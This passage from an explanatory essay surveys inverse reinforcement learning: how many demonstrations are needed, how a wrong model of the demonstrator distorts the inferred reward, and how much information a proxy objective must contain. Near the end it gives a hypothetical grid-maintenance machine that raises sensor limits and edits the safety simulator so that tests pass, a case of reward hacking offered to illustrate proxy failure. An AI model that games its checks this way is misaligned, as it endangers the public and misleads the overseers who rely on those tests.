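Zhao and colleagues also compare two kinds of feedback for recordings of someone other than the expert. In the first, the learner sees which action the expert would have taken in each state. In the second, it sees a yes-or-no label on the recorded action, which is "yes" if the expert ever takes that action in that state. The bound for the first kind has an additional term proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest probability with which the expert takes any action she uses. If she takes one of her actions once in 1,000 visits, Δ is 0.001, and the learner may wait a long time to see it. Labels remove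 this term because a single "yes" reveals that she uses the action. However, the additional term grows only with 1/ε, while the main term grows with 1/ε², so labels save a large share of the data only when the learner can accept a fairly rough answer.

### Fixing weights and narrowing them

When the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, the learner only has to find d weights. Under earlier guarantees, the error in how well the inferred reward explains the expert's behaviour fell as 1/√n, where n is the number of expert trajectories, so reducing the error to a tenth took 100 times as many trajectories. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that this error falls as 1/n once n is large enough, so the same reduction takes only ten times as many. The squared error in the weights also falls as 1/n.

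If the environment is deterministic and the expert follows the assumed decision rule, the total squared error is approximately λd/n, where λ measures how random the expert's choices are, d is the number of weights to estimate, and n is the number of trajectories. A hint that gives the exact weights of 5 out of 20 features reduces d from 20 to 15, so by this formula the learner could reach the same total error with a quarter fewer trajectories.

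A rough hint, such as that each weight lies within a small range around a known value, helps the learner only when there are few trajectories. The lower bound that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour derive from Fano's inequality holds for a range of any size, provided that the number of trajectories, n, is large enough. At that point the trajectories locate the weights more precisely than the hint does, and the learner needs as many as it would have needed without the hint.

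### An accurate set and an unknown reward

A learner can have a small error in these results without having found the true reward, because Metelli and colleagues measure the distance between two sets of rewards. An error of ε means that every reward in the true set has a counterpart in the estimated set that differs from it by at most ε, and vice versa. With an error of zero, the learner has exactly the right set, but for the rocket pilots that set still includes rewards that make discomfort worse than death. More data would only strengthen the evidence that those rewards belong in the set.

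Metelli and colleagues leave open what their guarantee implies for a single reward that an algorithm selects from the set, such as the one with the widest margin. Zhao and colleagues give conditions under which planning with an estimated reward is safe. The estimated reward must never exceed the true one, and the two must give nearly the same value to a near-optimal policy. Their method meets the first condition by subtracting a penalty wherever it has little data. But the guarantee compares the true and estimated rewards for the *same* V and L, and we cannot tell from the recordings which V and L belong to the expert.

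The error measure that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use has a similar limit. It scales each mistake in the reward weights by how much the mistake affects behaviour, so a mistake with no effect on behaviour counts as zero, however large it is. Their main theorem assumes that every change in the weights affects behaviour. When some changes don't, the analysis can be extended only by treating rewards that differ only by such a change as the same reward.

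A hint about the form of the reward can narrow the set of possible rewards but also make that set harder to estimate. In an example from Metelli and colleagues, the expert chooses between two actions that lead to the same two places. Suppose her action leads to the first place 51 per cent of the time and the other action does so 50 per cent of the time. If she cares only about where she ends up, her choice implies that she values the first place at least as much as the second. But a learner who estimates the 51 per cent as 49 will conclude the opposite. About 10,000 trials would make this mistake unlikely, by reducing the standard error to half a percentage point.

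Without the hint, the learner could also explain her choice by a small liking for the action itself, and a slight error in the probabilities would change the identified set only slightly. The hint that only places matter rules out this explanation, so the conclusion depends on which side of 50 per cent the estimate falls. The same can happen if the learner assumes that the reward is identical at every step, or that the expert's action is better by some minimum margin.

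### Fewer demonstrations or less computation

The 3-bit hint reduced the minimum number of demonstrations from 34 to 28. It may reduce computation much more. A learner that checks every candidate reward against the recordings would have 131,072 candidates to check instead of 1,048,576. Each bit of the hint lowers the minimum by two demonstrations and halves the number of candidates. A 10-bit hint would therefore lower the minimum from 34 demonstrations to 14 and shorten the search by a factor of about 1,000.

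A hint shortens the search only if the learner can list the remaining candidates directly. For example, if the hint is that the penalty for discomfort is below 20, the learner can skip every candidate with a penalty of 20 or more. If the hint concerns a complicated property of the whole reward, the learner may have to compute that property for every candidate, which could take more work than searching without the hint.

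There can also be a trade-off between the number of demonstrations and the amount of computation a method needs. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour compare two ways of fitting a reward when the environment is random. The first picks the reward under which the expert's recorded behaviour comes closest to optimal. This is a convex problem, so a search can't get stuck at a solution that is only better than its neighbours, but the method may need more trajectories than necessary. The second picks the reward that makes the recorded actions most probable. They expect it to need fewer trajectories, but the problem is not convex, and it is unclear whether it can be solved in a reasonable time. They do not know whether any method can keep both trajectories and computation low, even when there are few states.

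A rough guess at the weights might help because a search that starts close to the right weights is less likely to end at the wrong ones. The guess does not reduce the number of trajectories needed in the long run.

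## What a wrong model of the demonstrator does to the inferred reward

All these estimates of how many demonstrations an observer needs assume that the demonstrator follows the decision rule the observer attributes to her. If she doesn't, more demonstrations can make the observer more confident in a false reward. No simple rule describes people exactly, and Orsini and colleagues found in 2021 that data from people differ detectably from data generated by the standard rules. Skalse and Abate write that misspecifying the rule may be a manageable problem if a nearly correct rule leads to a nearly correct reward, but may be insurmountable in practice if it doesn't.

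### A street she has never heard of

The woman who walks to work by the river shows how such an error grows. Suppose that on each walk the ten extra minutes reduce her reward by 2 and the river view adds x. If she is soft-optimal and knows both roads, the log-odds that she takes the river road are x − 2. The observer thinks x is either 0 or 4, and that 0 is 99 times as likely as 4.

In fact, x is 0, and she takes the river road every morning because she has never heard of the street through the centre. Under the observer's rule, she would take the river road with probability 0.12 if x were 0 and 0.88 if x were 4, so each walk multiplies the odds in favour of 4 by about 7.4. After three walks, the observer thinks she is four times as likely to love the river as not. After ten, the odds are nearly five million to one. An app using this reward would never mention the centre street, but if someone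 told her about it, she would take it on 88 per cent of mornings.

Suppose the observer had allowed a 5 per cent chance that she didn't know about the centre street. Ten walks would then raise the probability that x is 4 from 1 per cent to only 6 per cent. With more walks, that probability would fall back towards 1 per cent, because a woman who knew both roads would eventually have taken the other one. Giving the right explanation a small initial probability is enough to prevent the mistake, but the observer has to think of that explanation to include it.

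Freedman, Shah and Dragan showed that errors about which options a person is choosing from can be catastrophic, but are not always.

### Actions, information and plans

*Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans, 2017) describes several other ways to misread a person. If we wrongly assume that someone could have taken an action, we may conclude that she preferred not to take it. It can also be unclear what counts as an action. In one example, someone attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. Software that labels the blow as an action will treat it as evidence of the pilot's values. An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm can't learn whether the label is right, because it never observes the mental processes that led to the blow.

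An observer can also infer the wrong reward by misjudging what a person knows. If a woman walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes she knew this may infer that she wanted a walk. An algorithm that monitors a man's typing may infer that he wants to reset his passwords, when in fact he keeps forgetting them.

Steinhardt and Evans simulated an observer with the wrong model of how a person plans. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious paper, and she finishes it on the last day. The observer knows that the work lowers her utility by 1 and tries to infer the reward for finishing. A perfectly rational person would do the work on the first day or never, because waiting brings a small penalty. In one version, the observer assumed that Alice was optimal apart from random noise. After she had waited for six days, the observer was very confident that the reward was too small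 to justify the work. When she did finish, the observer's estimate returned almost to its starting point, since the observer now attributed all nine days to noise. In a second version, the observer's model allowed for *hyperbolic discounting*, in which the value of a reward falls steeply over the first days of delay and more slowly after that. This observer never became confident that she didn't care about the paper.

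A simple version shows how hyperbolic discounting leads to delay. Suppose a delay of t days divides value by 1 + t, and Alice will receive her reward the day after the deadline. The work takes 1 unit of effort today but seems like only 1/2 if she leaves it until tomorrow, so she waits. The next day, she makes the same comparison. On the last day, waiting would mean losing the reward. A reward of 10 due tomorrow is worth 5 to her, so she does the work. Her behaviour therefore fits a reward ten times as large as the effort, although an observer using the first model would have concluded for most of the nine days that she hardly cared.

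### Good predictions from the wrong reward

A wrong reward can still predict behaviour well. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who spends 99 days on boring tasks to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts her actions correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A model that includes her real goal could be right every day, but if it is wrong about her plan on just two days, a method that selects the more accurate model will choose the wrong reward. The mistake matters if a shortcut to the goal appears, because the chosen model predicts that she will ignore it and carry on with the boring tasks.

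A closer look at the demonstrator's behaviour might reveal her goal. For example, a student preparing for an exam may skip chapters it doesn't cover. Steinhardt and Evans consider this a reasonable objection, but point out that a similar expectation proved wrong in language modelling. Linguistic theory suggested that models representing the tree structure of sentences would predict the next word better, but simpler models without it did better in practice. This is only an analogy, but it shows that a more accurate account of how data arise doesn't always give the best predictions.

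Their example of Bob, a long-term smoker, is harder to resolve. Bob would keep smoking even if a treatment that always worked were available. The theory that he values smoking therefore predicts his behaviour correctly in a wide range of situations, including ones that have never arisen, but most of us wouldn't want an assistant to offer him cigarettes at random moments. A new situation could expose the error about the boring tasks, but further tests of Bob's behaviour may never show whether he values smoking or is addicted to it, which is an everyday example of the no-free-lunch theorem.

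Steinhardt and Evans mention one possible way to connect prediction with values. People may choose more in line with their values after thinking for a long time, consulting experts or trying each option, so an observer could try to predict what a person would choose after that kind of reflection. But the claim that reflection brings people closer to their values is itself a normative assumption.

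### Which errors are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors in the decision rule do no harm. Let f be the rule that the observer assumes and g the rule that the demonstrator follows. She has the true reward R\*, so her policy is g(R\*). The observer looks for a reward R′ that would produce the same policy under his own rule, so that

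f(R′) = g(R\*).

The error is harmless if R′ and R\* always have the same best policies. A stricter standard requires them to rank all policies in the same order. The theorems assume that there are finitely many states and actions, that the demonstrator can reach every state, and that the observer knows the demonstrator's policy exactly. They also require that this policy be possible under the observer's rule, but they allow any reward.

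| Rule the observer assumes | When the best policies are still right | When the ranking of all policies is still right |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | She takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | She is Boltzmann-rational, with any degree of randomness |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | She follows the same rule, with any degree of randomness |
| Optimal, taking every best action | Only if the rule is exactly right | Never guaranteed, even if the rule is right |

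The first row shows a case where an approximate rule is enough. Suppose a person takes the best action nine times out of ten, regardless of the stakes. An observer who assumes she is Boltzmann-rational will be wrong about how strong her preferences are, but he will still find the best policies. An observer who assumes she is optimal will infer that the actions she takes are exactly the best ones, so a single lapse will mislead him.

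Confusing the two soft rules can lead an observer to the wrong conclusion, even though the rules look very similar. The maximum causal entropy student described earlier stays in the café 55 per cent of the time, although going to the library is the better plan. An observer who assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational will conclude that she should stay in the café, because she does so more often. The mistake is fairly minor, since staying in the café lowers her total reward by 0.17.

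### A wrong discount factor

The observer must also specify how much the demonstrator cares about the future (the discount factor) and where her actions lead (the transition probabilities). Skalse and Abate prove that if the observer has the wrong discount factor, none of the three rules guarantees an inferred reward with the right best policies, except where the demonstrator's actions don't affect where she goes next. The same is true of the wrong transition probabilities. The discount factor result extends to any rule under which potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged, and the transition probability result extends to any rule under which redistribution does. Skalse and Abate find the first result surprising because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

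For example, suppose a student stays with probability 0.8 in the library and 0.6 in the café. She follows the maximum causal entropy rule with a discount factor of 0.5. The observer may have the wrong discount factor, but his other assumptions are correct, including her rule and that staying is worth 0 to her in both places.

| Discount factor the observer assumes | Inferred reward for setting out from the café | Best plan from the café |
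|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (correct) | −0.12 | Stay |
| 0.6 | 0.03 | Go to the library |
| 0.9 | 2.18 | Go to the library |

An error of 0.1 in the discount factor reverses the recommendation. Following the wrong advice would leave the student only 0.12 worse off, but relying on the inferred reward can lead to a larger loss when her options change. Suppose the path closes and she would have to take a taxi at an additional cost of 1. The observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 would still recommend the trip and expect it to be worth 1.18 to her, when it would be worth −1.12.

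Some errors of this kind cancel out. If the student is Boltzmann-rational and the observer assumes so, he can infer her reward with the wrong discount factor, plan with the same wrong factor in the same environment, and still recommend the right actions. This works because the actions she takes most often are the best ones in both calculations. The theorem is stricter because it compares the true and inferred rewards under a single discount factor, as would happen if someone later corrected a machine's settings.

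A wrong transition probability has a similar effect. Suppose a commuter chooses each morning between a bus, which is worth 0 to him, and a ferry, which fails to sail on 10 per cent of mornings. The observer knows that a crossing is worth 1 to the commuter, but not the penalty z for turning up when the ferry doesn't sail. If the commuter is soft-optimal and takes the ferry on two mornings in five, then 0.9 − 0.1z must equal the logarithm of 2/3, or about −0.4, so z is about 13. An observer who thinks the ferry fails on 20 per cent of mornings will infer that z is only about 6. If the observer then learns the correct failure rate but keeps this estimate of z, he will calculate that the ferry is worth 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and recommend it every day, although it is actually worth about −0.4, less than the bus.

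### How large the error can be

The theorems so far treat a slight difference between two rewards the same as complete opposition. Skalse and Abate wrote in 2022 that if the discount factor and transition probabilities were nearly right, the inferred best policies would "presumably" be similar to the true ones, but they left this case for later work.

Two years later, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied the size of these errors in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measure errors with the STARC distance, which runs from 0 for identical rankings of policies to 1 for opposite ones. Ordinary distance would be misleading, because multiplying a reward by 1,000 moves it a long way without changing any incentive, while a very small reward and its negative are close together but have opposite incentives. Skalse and Abate call a rule f *ε-robust*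 to g if the inferred reward is never further than ε from the true one, the error also stays within ε when f is correct, and f can produce every policy that g can. They conclude that IRL is highly sensitive, because very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors.

An observer can't guarantee an error below 1/2 by getting the discount factor nearly right. By the earlier result, two rewards that produce the same behaviour under one discount factor can be at a distance of 1, or nearly 1, when measured with another, even if the two factors differ only slightly. The observer infers the same reward whichever of the two is true, so by the triangle inequality, the inferred reward must be at least about 1/2 away from one of them. If we measure distance with the demonstrator's own discount factor, the argument applies instead to pairs of rewards that the observer might infer. The same reasoning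 applies to transition probabilities.

This guarantee covers every possible reward, including strange ones that the observer may be able to rule out. Skalse and Abate (2022) give an extreme example in which only one transition has a nonzero reward. An error in the discount factor then does no harm, because it never changes which policies are best.

The STARC distance can also make a minor error look serious. Suppose the woman slightly prefers the river road and would take it on 51 per cent of mornings. She sometimes follows a neighbour who goes through the centre, which lowers the figure to 49. An observer who doesn't know about the neighbour will infer the opposite preference, and the distance will be 1. But the distance ignores how strong a preference is, and hers may be so weak that the mistake hardly matters. The mistake would matter more if she cared a great deal about the river but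 chose almost at random because she was half asleep.

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), Hong, Bhatia and Dragan showed that small, specially constructed biases in a person's behaviour can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. More hopefully, they also proved that, under certain conditions, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person. They checked these results on control tasks with simulated and human data.

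One of their conditions, strong log-concavity, requires the probability of the recordings to fall steeply enough as the reward moves away from the one that fits best. The choice between two roads shows why this matters. If an error of one percentage point in the observer's model leads him to infer a preference from a frequency of 51 per cent instead of 50, his estimate changes by 0.04. If he uses 99 per cent instead of 98, it changes by 0.70. The same error has about 18 times the effect because a person who almost always makes the same choice reveals little about how strongly she prefers it.

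Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues' optimistic result for using ordinary distance and for assuming that a single reward fits the data best, which is rarely true. They also note that Hong and colleagues don't establish whether strong log-concavity usually holds. These limits are serious, but a better model of the person can still reliably lead to a better reward if hints have already removed the ambiguity and her choices vary enough to reveal the strength of her preferences.

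### Learning a person's biases from data

Some researchers have tried to make the decision rule more realistic, for example by including hyperbolic discounting or attitudes to risk, while others have tried to learn the rule. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), Shah, Gundotra, Abbeel and Dragan trained a neural network to represent how a demonstrator plans. Their demonstrators were simulated agents that moved around small grids, and some had biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. They measured how much true reward a machine would collect if it planned with the reward it had inferred.

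When the method learned the planner and the reward together with no further assumptions, the machine collected almost none of the true reward, as we would expect from the no-free-lunch theorem.

Shah and colleagues then tried two ways to restrict the possible combinations of planner and reward. In the first, they assumed that the demonstrator was close to optimal, so they trained the network to imitate an optimal planner before fitting it to the demonstrator. In the second, they provided the true rewards for some tasks, so the network could learn the demonstrator's biases there and use them to infer rewards elsewhere. Both methods made the inferred rewards useful again, and learning the biases could work better than assuming the wrong ones. But the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, which cancelled part of the gain. Skalse and Abate cite the experiment as evidence that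 the approach has significant practical difficulties.

The known rewards in this experiment are useful mainly because they help the observer learn the demonstrator's decision rule, which he can then apply to tasks where the rewards are unknown. This works only if she has the same biases in both kinds of task. She may not. For example, someone who plans well at chess may still put off writing a paper until the last day.

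### When a bias reveals more

In *Human Irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) represented different biases as changes to the equation that defines optimal behaviour, then measured how well an observer could infer the reward with the right and the wrong model of the demonstrator. Treating a systematically biased person as merely noisy could be worse than ignoring her behaviour and keeping the initial probabilities. But some biased demonstrators revealed more about their rewards than a perfectly rational one if the observer modelled them correctly.

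An observer can sometimes learn more from an impulsive person's choice than from a rational person's. Suppose a woman passes a fruit stall on her way to a cake shop one street further on, and has time to stop at only one of them. Cake is worth 3 to her, and fruit is worth either 1 or 2. If she is rational and doesn't mind the extra street, she goes to the cake shop in both cases, so the observer learns nothing about how much she values fruit. If she is instead impulsive and counts anything a street away at half its value, the cake seems worth 1.5, so she stops for fruit if it is worth 2 and walks on if it is worth 1. The observer can then tell from her choice which value is right, and gains one bit of information if the two were equally likely beforehand.

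An observer who thinks the demonstrator is rational will see her stop for fruit and wrongly conclude that she prefers it to cake. The observer also needs to know how impulsive she is. If she counted the cake at a quarter of its value, she would stop for fruit in both cases, and if she counted it at three-quarters, she would walk on in both. Her bias therefore helps an observer infer her reward only if the observer already knows something about that bias.

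### Telling beliefs from preferences

Many apparent mistakes come from the demonstrator's beliefs. The commuter who takes the ferry on two mornings in five acts on his own estimate of the risk, which may be wrong. If he thinks the ferry fails on 10 per cent of mornings, his behaviour implies a penalty of about 13, and if he thinks it fails on 20 per cent, about 6. The observer has one equation with two unknowns, the penalty and the risk he believes in, so his choices alone cannot determine either.

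The problem is much larger when there are many states. With 100 states and 4 actions, a demonstrator's beliefs about where each action leads add 39,600 unknown numbers to the 400 in the reward. Rawat and Rust explain that economists usually handle this by assuming *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. The observer can then estimate the probabilities from records of what happened and treat them as known. IRL methods that work directly from recorded transitions, without modelling the environment, implicitly make the same assumption.

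If the observer knows the reward instead, he can infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust give the example of professional tennis, which Anderson and colleagues studied in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (2025). An observer can reasonably assume that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the observer can then infer from the direction of each serve how the server thinks direction affects the chance of winning. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the players serve suboptimally because their beliefs are distorted. Without the assumption about the reward, an observer could have explained the same serves as a liking for certain directions.

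Knowing part of the reward can be enough to infer the rest. Suppose the ferry company starts to pay compensation worth 5 to the commuter whenever the ferry doesn't sail. If he thinks this happens on 10 per cent of mornings, the offer adds 0.5 to his log-odds of choosing the ferry, and he will take it 52 per cent of the time. If he thinks it happens on 20 per cent of mornings, the offer adds 1, and he will take it 64 per cent of the time. The observer can infer his belief from the size of the change, and then work out the original penalty. This assumes that he is soft-optimal, that the observer knows how random his choices are and what the compensation is worth to him, and that the offer doesn't make him think the ferry has become less reliable.

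The discount factor presents a similar difficulty. Rawat and Rust report that, under rational expectations, an observer can infer the discount factor from behaviour if the reward meets certain restrictions. An observer can also identify both the discount factor and the reward from recordings of experts who plan over different lengths of time. But Rawat and Rust note that relatively little research has studied people who are only partly rational, including whether a poor choice comes from a false belief or from an inability to find the best option.

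Field experiments can test whether the assumptions hold well enough for a particular use. Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026), in *Consumer Engagement with Sequential Content*, modelled readers who decide after each chapter of a serial whether to continue. They assumed that stopping has a reward of 0, which let them separate the value of the next chapter from the value of the story still to come. According to Rawat and Rust, a model fitted to a control group accurately predicted how a treatment group's behaviour would change. This is a harder test than predicting more of the same behaviour, and it supports using the model to choose prices. But a reader who can't stop might respond the same way as one who is glad to continue, so the test can't show whether the next chapter is good for her.

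## How much extra information would be enough

If a reader told the serial's publisher which of her late nights she considered mistakes, the publisher could distinguish compulsion from pleasure. Nobody can label every choice they make, so a learner has to generalize from the labelled choices to the rest. How many labels it needs depends on what it already knows about people.

A hint that leads a particular learner to the right reward can be much shorter than the total information about a person's values that the learner's objective (the reward it goes on to maximise) must contain. Similarly, because a library already has its books, a librarian can direct a reader to any one of a million of them with about 20 bits, although copying out that book may take millions of bits.

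### A short program that finds a long reward

Behaviour alone fits every reward, so an observer needs a normative assumption to infer an agent's values. That assumption can be much shorter than the values it picks out. Suppose the observer can read an artificial agent's code. A short program searches the code for a component that takes a history of actions and observations and returns a number, and for a second component that takes the first one and a history and returns an action. If the program can verify that the agent always acts by running the second component on the first, it returns the first as the agent's reward. Otherwise it returns a reward of zero for everything.

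The reward might take a billion bits to write down and the search program only ten thousand, because the program describes only the reward's form. The program can succeed on many agents but not all. By Rice's theorem, no program can determine for all possible code whether the code behaves in a given way.

The form alone doesn't determine the sign of the reward, so the program could still label what an agent avoids as what the agent wants. Requiring the second component to maximize the reward would fix this and add only a few bits.

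A human brain isn't divided into two such components, so the program would return zero for every person. A version that worked on people would need many assumptions about how human minds are built. But it could ignore all other kinds of agent, and there is no reason to expect in advance that the program would be as long as the values it returned.

Telling a mind's knowledge from its preferences may be difficult even with a complete diagram of the mind. In a July 2020 talk, Armstrong drew an agent in which observations feed into knowledge, knowledge influences preferences, and the two together produce actions. If someone erased the labels, they could put them back with "knowledge" and "preferences" swapped, and the diagram would still make sense.

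### A few labels and a library

We could also give the learner examples instead of a program. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic scenario in which people label a few cases, for example by marking one instance of anchoring as a bias. The learner generalises from these labels to its own categories of preference, belief and bias. If its categories match ours, it can learn from psychology papers, encyclopaedias and novels, which contain much about what people want and where they go wrong.

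A learner that had read all of this would still need the labels, because writing is also behaviour. Without them, it would learn from a paper on anchoring only that a psychologist would write such a paper. In his talk, Armstrong guessed that the first 2 per cent of the work might be the hardest and the other 98 per cent easy.

In the pessimistic scenario, the learner's categories match ours on the labelled examples but differ from ours elsewhere. Anchoring, such as the effect of a random number on a price, is formally very similar to a taste, and Armstrong thinks it may have more in common with some preferences than with other biases, such as hindsight bias. The brain also reuses its parts, so moral feelings about purity, for example, draw on disgust. If people label anchoring as an error, the learner might classify every influence of an irrelevant detail as an error, and disregard a woman's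 wish to have her cake on a pretty plate. More labels would correct this mistake, but the learner could make others in cases nobody had labelled.

More reading may not help such a learner, because people write for readers who already understand people. Armstrong's example is a remark attributed to Herodotus that civil strife is as much worse than war as war is worse than peace. A sensible reader asks whether the quotation is genuine, what Herodotus had lived through and how war has changed since. This relies on the understanding of preferences and biases that the learner was supposed to get from the text. Greater intelligence would not solve the problem either. Even an ideal learner with unlimited computing power would misclassify images if its labels were wrong or did not settle the difficult cases.

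People interpret each other easily, which seems to favour the optimistic scenario because the learner might find and copy the part of the brain that does this. But that part may be as entangled with the rest of the brain as preferences are with biases, in which case the learner would need labels to find it too.

A commenter suggested reducing the number of labels by comparing what people do with what they approve of. People are often more impatient in their actions than in their judgements. If the same preferences produce both, the difference must come from a bias in at least one of them. The commenter still expected the learner to need some labels, and considered how many the method would save an empirical question. The method can't detect a bias that affects actions and approval equally, as when the programmer overlooked a vulnerability and then approved the code.

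### What the learner already knows

The *conditional description length* of a reward r, given background knowledge B, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs r when it can use B. This is the conditional form of Kolmogorov complexity. If someone who knows B gives r the probability P(r|B), an efficient code can identify r with about

−log₂ P(r|B) bits.

Prior knowledge reduces the extra information needed to identify what typical people want, but increases it for unusual people. Suppose a language model has learned from text that, of every 16 people who take the longer road by a river, 15 want the view and one wants the exercise. Identifying the view then takes about 0.1 bits on average, and identifying exercise takes 4. An observer who thought the two equally likely would need 1 bit for either.

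Pass (2026), in *The Value of a Prompt*, proposes a way to measure what a hint is worth to a particular language model. In the simplest version, the value of a prompt p for a target z is

log₂ [P(z|p) / P(z)],

where P is the probability that the model outputs z. If the woman says she is training for a race, and this raises the probability of exercise from 1/16 to 1/2, her remark is worth 3 bits. If she actually walks for the view, the same remark is worth about −0.9 bits, because it makes the right answer less likely. Mutual information is the average of such values over everything that might be true and everything she might say.

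For models that reason before answering, Pass also adds the logarithm of the amount of computation that reasoning takes. A prompt worth b bits then divides the computation typically needed to reproduce the target by 2ᵇ. A list of the rewards that fit a person's behaviour could therefore be worth 10 bits if it reduced the computation needed to reach the answer by a factor of about 1,000, even though it carries no new information about her. Both versions require someone to specify the target, so we can use them to score a hint once we know the right reward, but not to identify that reward.

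A language model used as a prior may seem to recover people's values when it only reproduces common opinion. A test in which most people want the same thing gives little evidence of which it is doing. In the river example, a model that always answered "the view" would be right about 15 walkers out of 16 without learning anything about any of them. A more informative test would be whether the model changes its answer for the sixteenth walker when she mentions the race.

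Predictions based on what similar people like can still be useful. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) gives the example of Spotify, which can predict whether someone will enjoy a band they have never heard. He doubts that this approach extends to highly personal situations, or to new technologies and catastrophes, which have no earlier cases to learn from.

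### Inferring values from other values

People have far more values than their behaviour ever shows. De Font-Reaulx has never had a scorpion in his bedroom, so nobody has seen him run away from one. He calls the task of predicting such values from a limited sample the *value generalization problem*. People seem to solve it easily. For example, he is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom either.

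His explanation is that we value many things because of their effects on other things we value. His example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine. If she doesn't value the vaccine in itself, its value to her is the harm of flu multiplied by how much she thinks the vaccine lowers her risk. Suppose flu is 100 units worse for her than staying healthy, and she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 10 per cent to 4 per cent. The vaccine is then worth 6 units to her. An observer who knows that she dislikes flu and trusts vaccines can predict that she will want a flu vaccine, even if nobody has ever offered her one.

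An observer can also work backwards from her getting the vaccine to her dislike of flu. De Font-Reaulx argues that standard IRL misses this step because it may just record "vaccinated" as a rewarding state. An observer who inferred only that reward would have no reason to expect her to want a new tablet that prevented flu.

This could greatly reduce the information a learner needs. If thousands of Miriam's values follow from a few basic ones and her beliefs, a hint about a basic value helps the learner infer all of them. But the learner has to know her beliefs, and inferring a basic value from her behaviour is as ambiguous as before. She may have wanted the vaccine only because her employer required it. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what a machine should do when a value rests on a false belief, as when someone smokes because they think it is harmless. His argument gives a reason to think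 values have a structure, but doesn't establish how many basic values there are.

### When the objective has to contain many bits

Even if a learner needs little help, the objective it needs may contain a great deal of information. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that the amount would be impractically large for a very capable machine. In their model, the true reward r\* assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each outcome, which may be a whole history of future events. The machine doesn't know r\* and instead maximises a *proxy reward* r̂, an approximation that designers write by hand or fit to data such as people's choices.

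In one example from Marklund and colleagues, a machine maintains the software for an electricity grid, and its proxy reward is based on the number of power cuts and failed safety simulations. Most power cuts happen because protective equipment shuts down part of the grid when a sensor reading exceeds a limit. The machine therefore raises the limits and edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. This earns a high proxy reward but creates a high risk of a disastrous blackout. The designers could patch this fault once they had found it, but Marklund and colleagues think there are too many possible faults to list in advance.

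They define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines:

- V₀ is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or r\*. A robot with random settings falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless.
- V̄ is the best expected true reward when a fully capable machine maximises a reward chosen without any such information. This robot might rearrange the world for a purpose that nobody shares. The standard deviation of the true reward in this case is σ̄.

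An expected true reward counts as catastrophic if it is below the *catastrophe threshold* V†, which can be any number from V̄ + σ̄/2 up to V₀.

Suppose a designer sends the machine a message of k bits, and the proxy depends on r\* only through that message. The message has at most k bits of entropy. By the data-processing inequality, the proxy can't contain more information about r\* than the message does, so

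k ≥ I(r\*; r̂).

If the message can vary in length, its average length may be slightly lower, by at most about 21 bits for a million bits of mutual information.

The main theorem gives a lower limit on I(r\*; r̂) under the following conditions:

- The sets of outcomes, policies and possible environments are countable, and the true and proxy rewards depend only on the outcome.
- Given r\*, the proxy is independent of the environment.
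- The proxy has a highest-ranked outcome, a second-highest and so on, with ties allowed.
- The machine knows the environment and follows a policy that maximises the expected proxy reward. Such a policy exists, and the machine breaks ties by a fixed order of outcome distributions, then of policies.
- Once the policy has determined the probabilities of the outcomes, which outcome occurs has no further connection to the environment or the rewards.
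- Some reward chosen without information achieves the best value V̄, and V̄ is at least 0.
- r\* is independent of which distributions over outcomes the environment makes achievable.
- The true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution.
- The machine avoids catastrophe, so its expected true reward is at least V†.

Let u = V̄ + σ̄/2. For each outcome, take the highest probability with which any policy could bring it about, and average this over the possible environments. Let p be the largest of these averages (or the limit they approach). The theorem states that

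I(r\*; r̂) ≥ d(V†, u) / p,

where d(v, u) = v log₂(v/u) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − u)). This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different a coin that lands heads with probability v is from one with probability u.

The division by p arises because the designer has to fix the proxy before anyone knows which outcomes will be possible. In a simplified version of the proof, outcomes fall at random into 1,000 groups, and only one group will be available. The machine picks the outcome in that group that the proxy ranks highest. Suppose 1 per cent of outcomes are safe, and the designer wants the machine to pick a safe one at least half the time. This takes at least 2.3 bits of information per group. Because any group might be the available one, the proxy needs at least 2,300 bits in total, nearly all of them about outcomes that will never be possible.

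### How large the bound is

Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one complete outcome might take terabytes, and that the proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. The formula gives such large numbers only under extreme conditions. If p is one in a million, V† is 0.5 and u is 0.01, the bound is 2.3 million bits, or about 300 kilobytes, which is less than many photographs take up. Reducing u to one in a trillion raises it only to about 19 million bits, because the bound grows with the logarithm of 1/u. For d to reach a terabyte, u would have to be about 2 to the power of −16 trillion. A value that small is conceivable if an outcome is a complete record of what a machine's sensors will detect, since nearly all possible records are noise.

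The assumption that rewards are independent across outcomes is the hardest to accept. It means learning how terrible one blackout is gives no information about a blackout one minute longer. If de Font-Reaulx is right about the structure of values, the rewards of all outcomes depend on a much smaller set of numbers. Suppose r\* is a weighted sum of 100 known features, and each weight takes 10 bits to specify. Then the entropy of r\* is at most 1,000 bits, however many outcomes there are, and its mutual information with any proxy can't exceed that.

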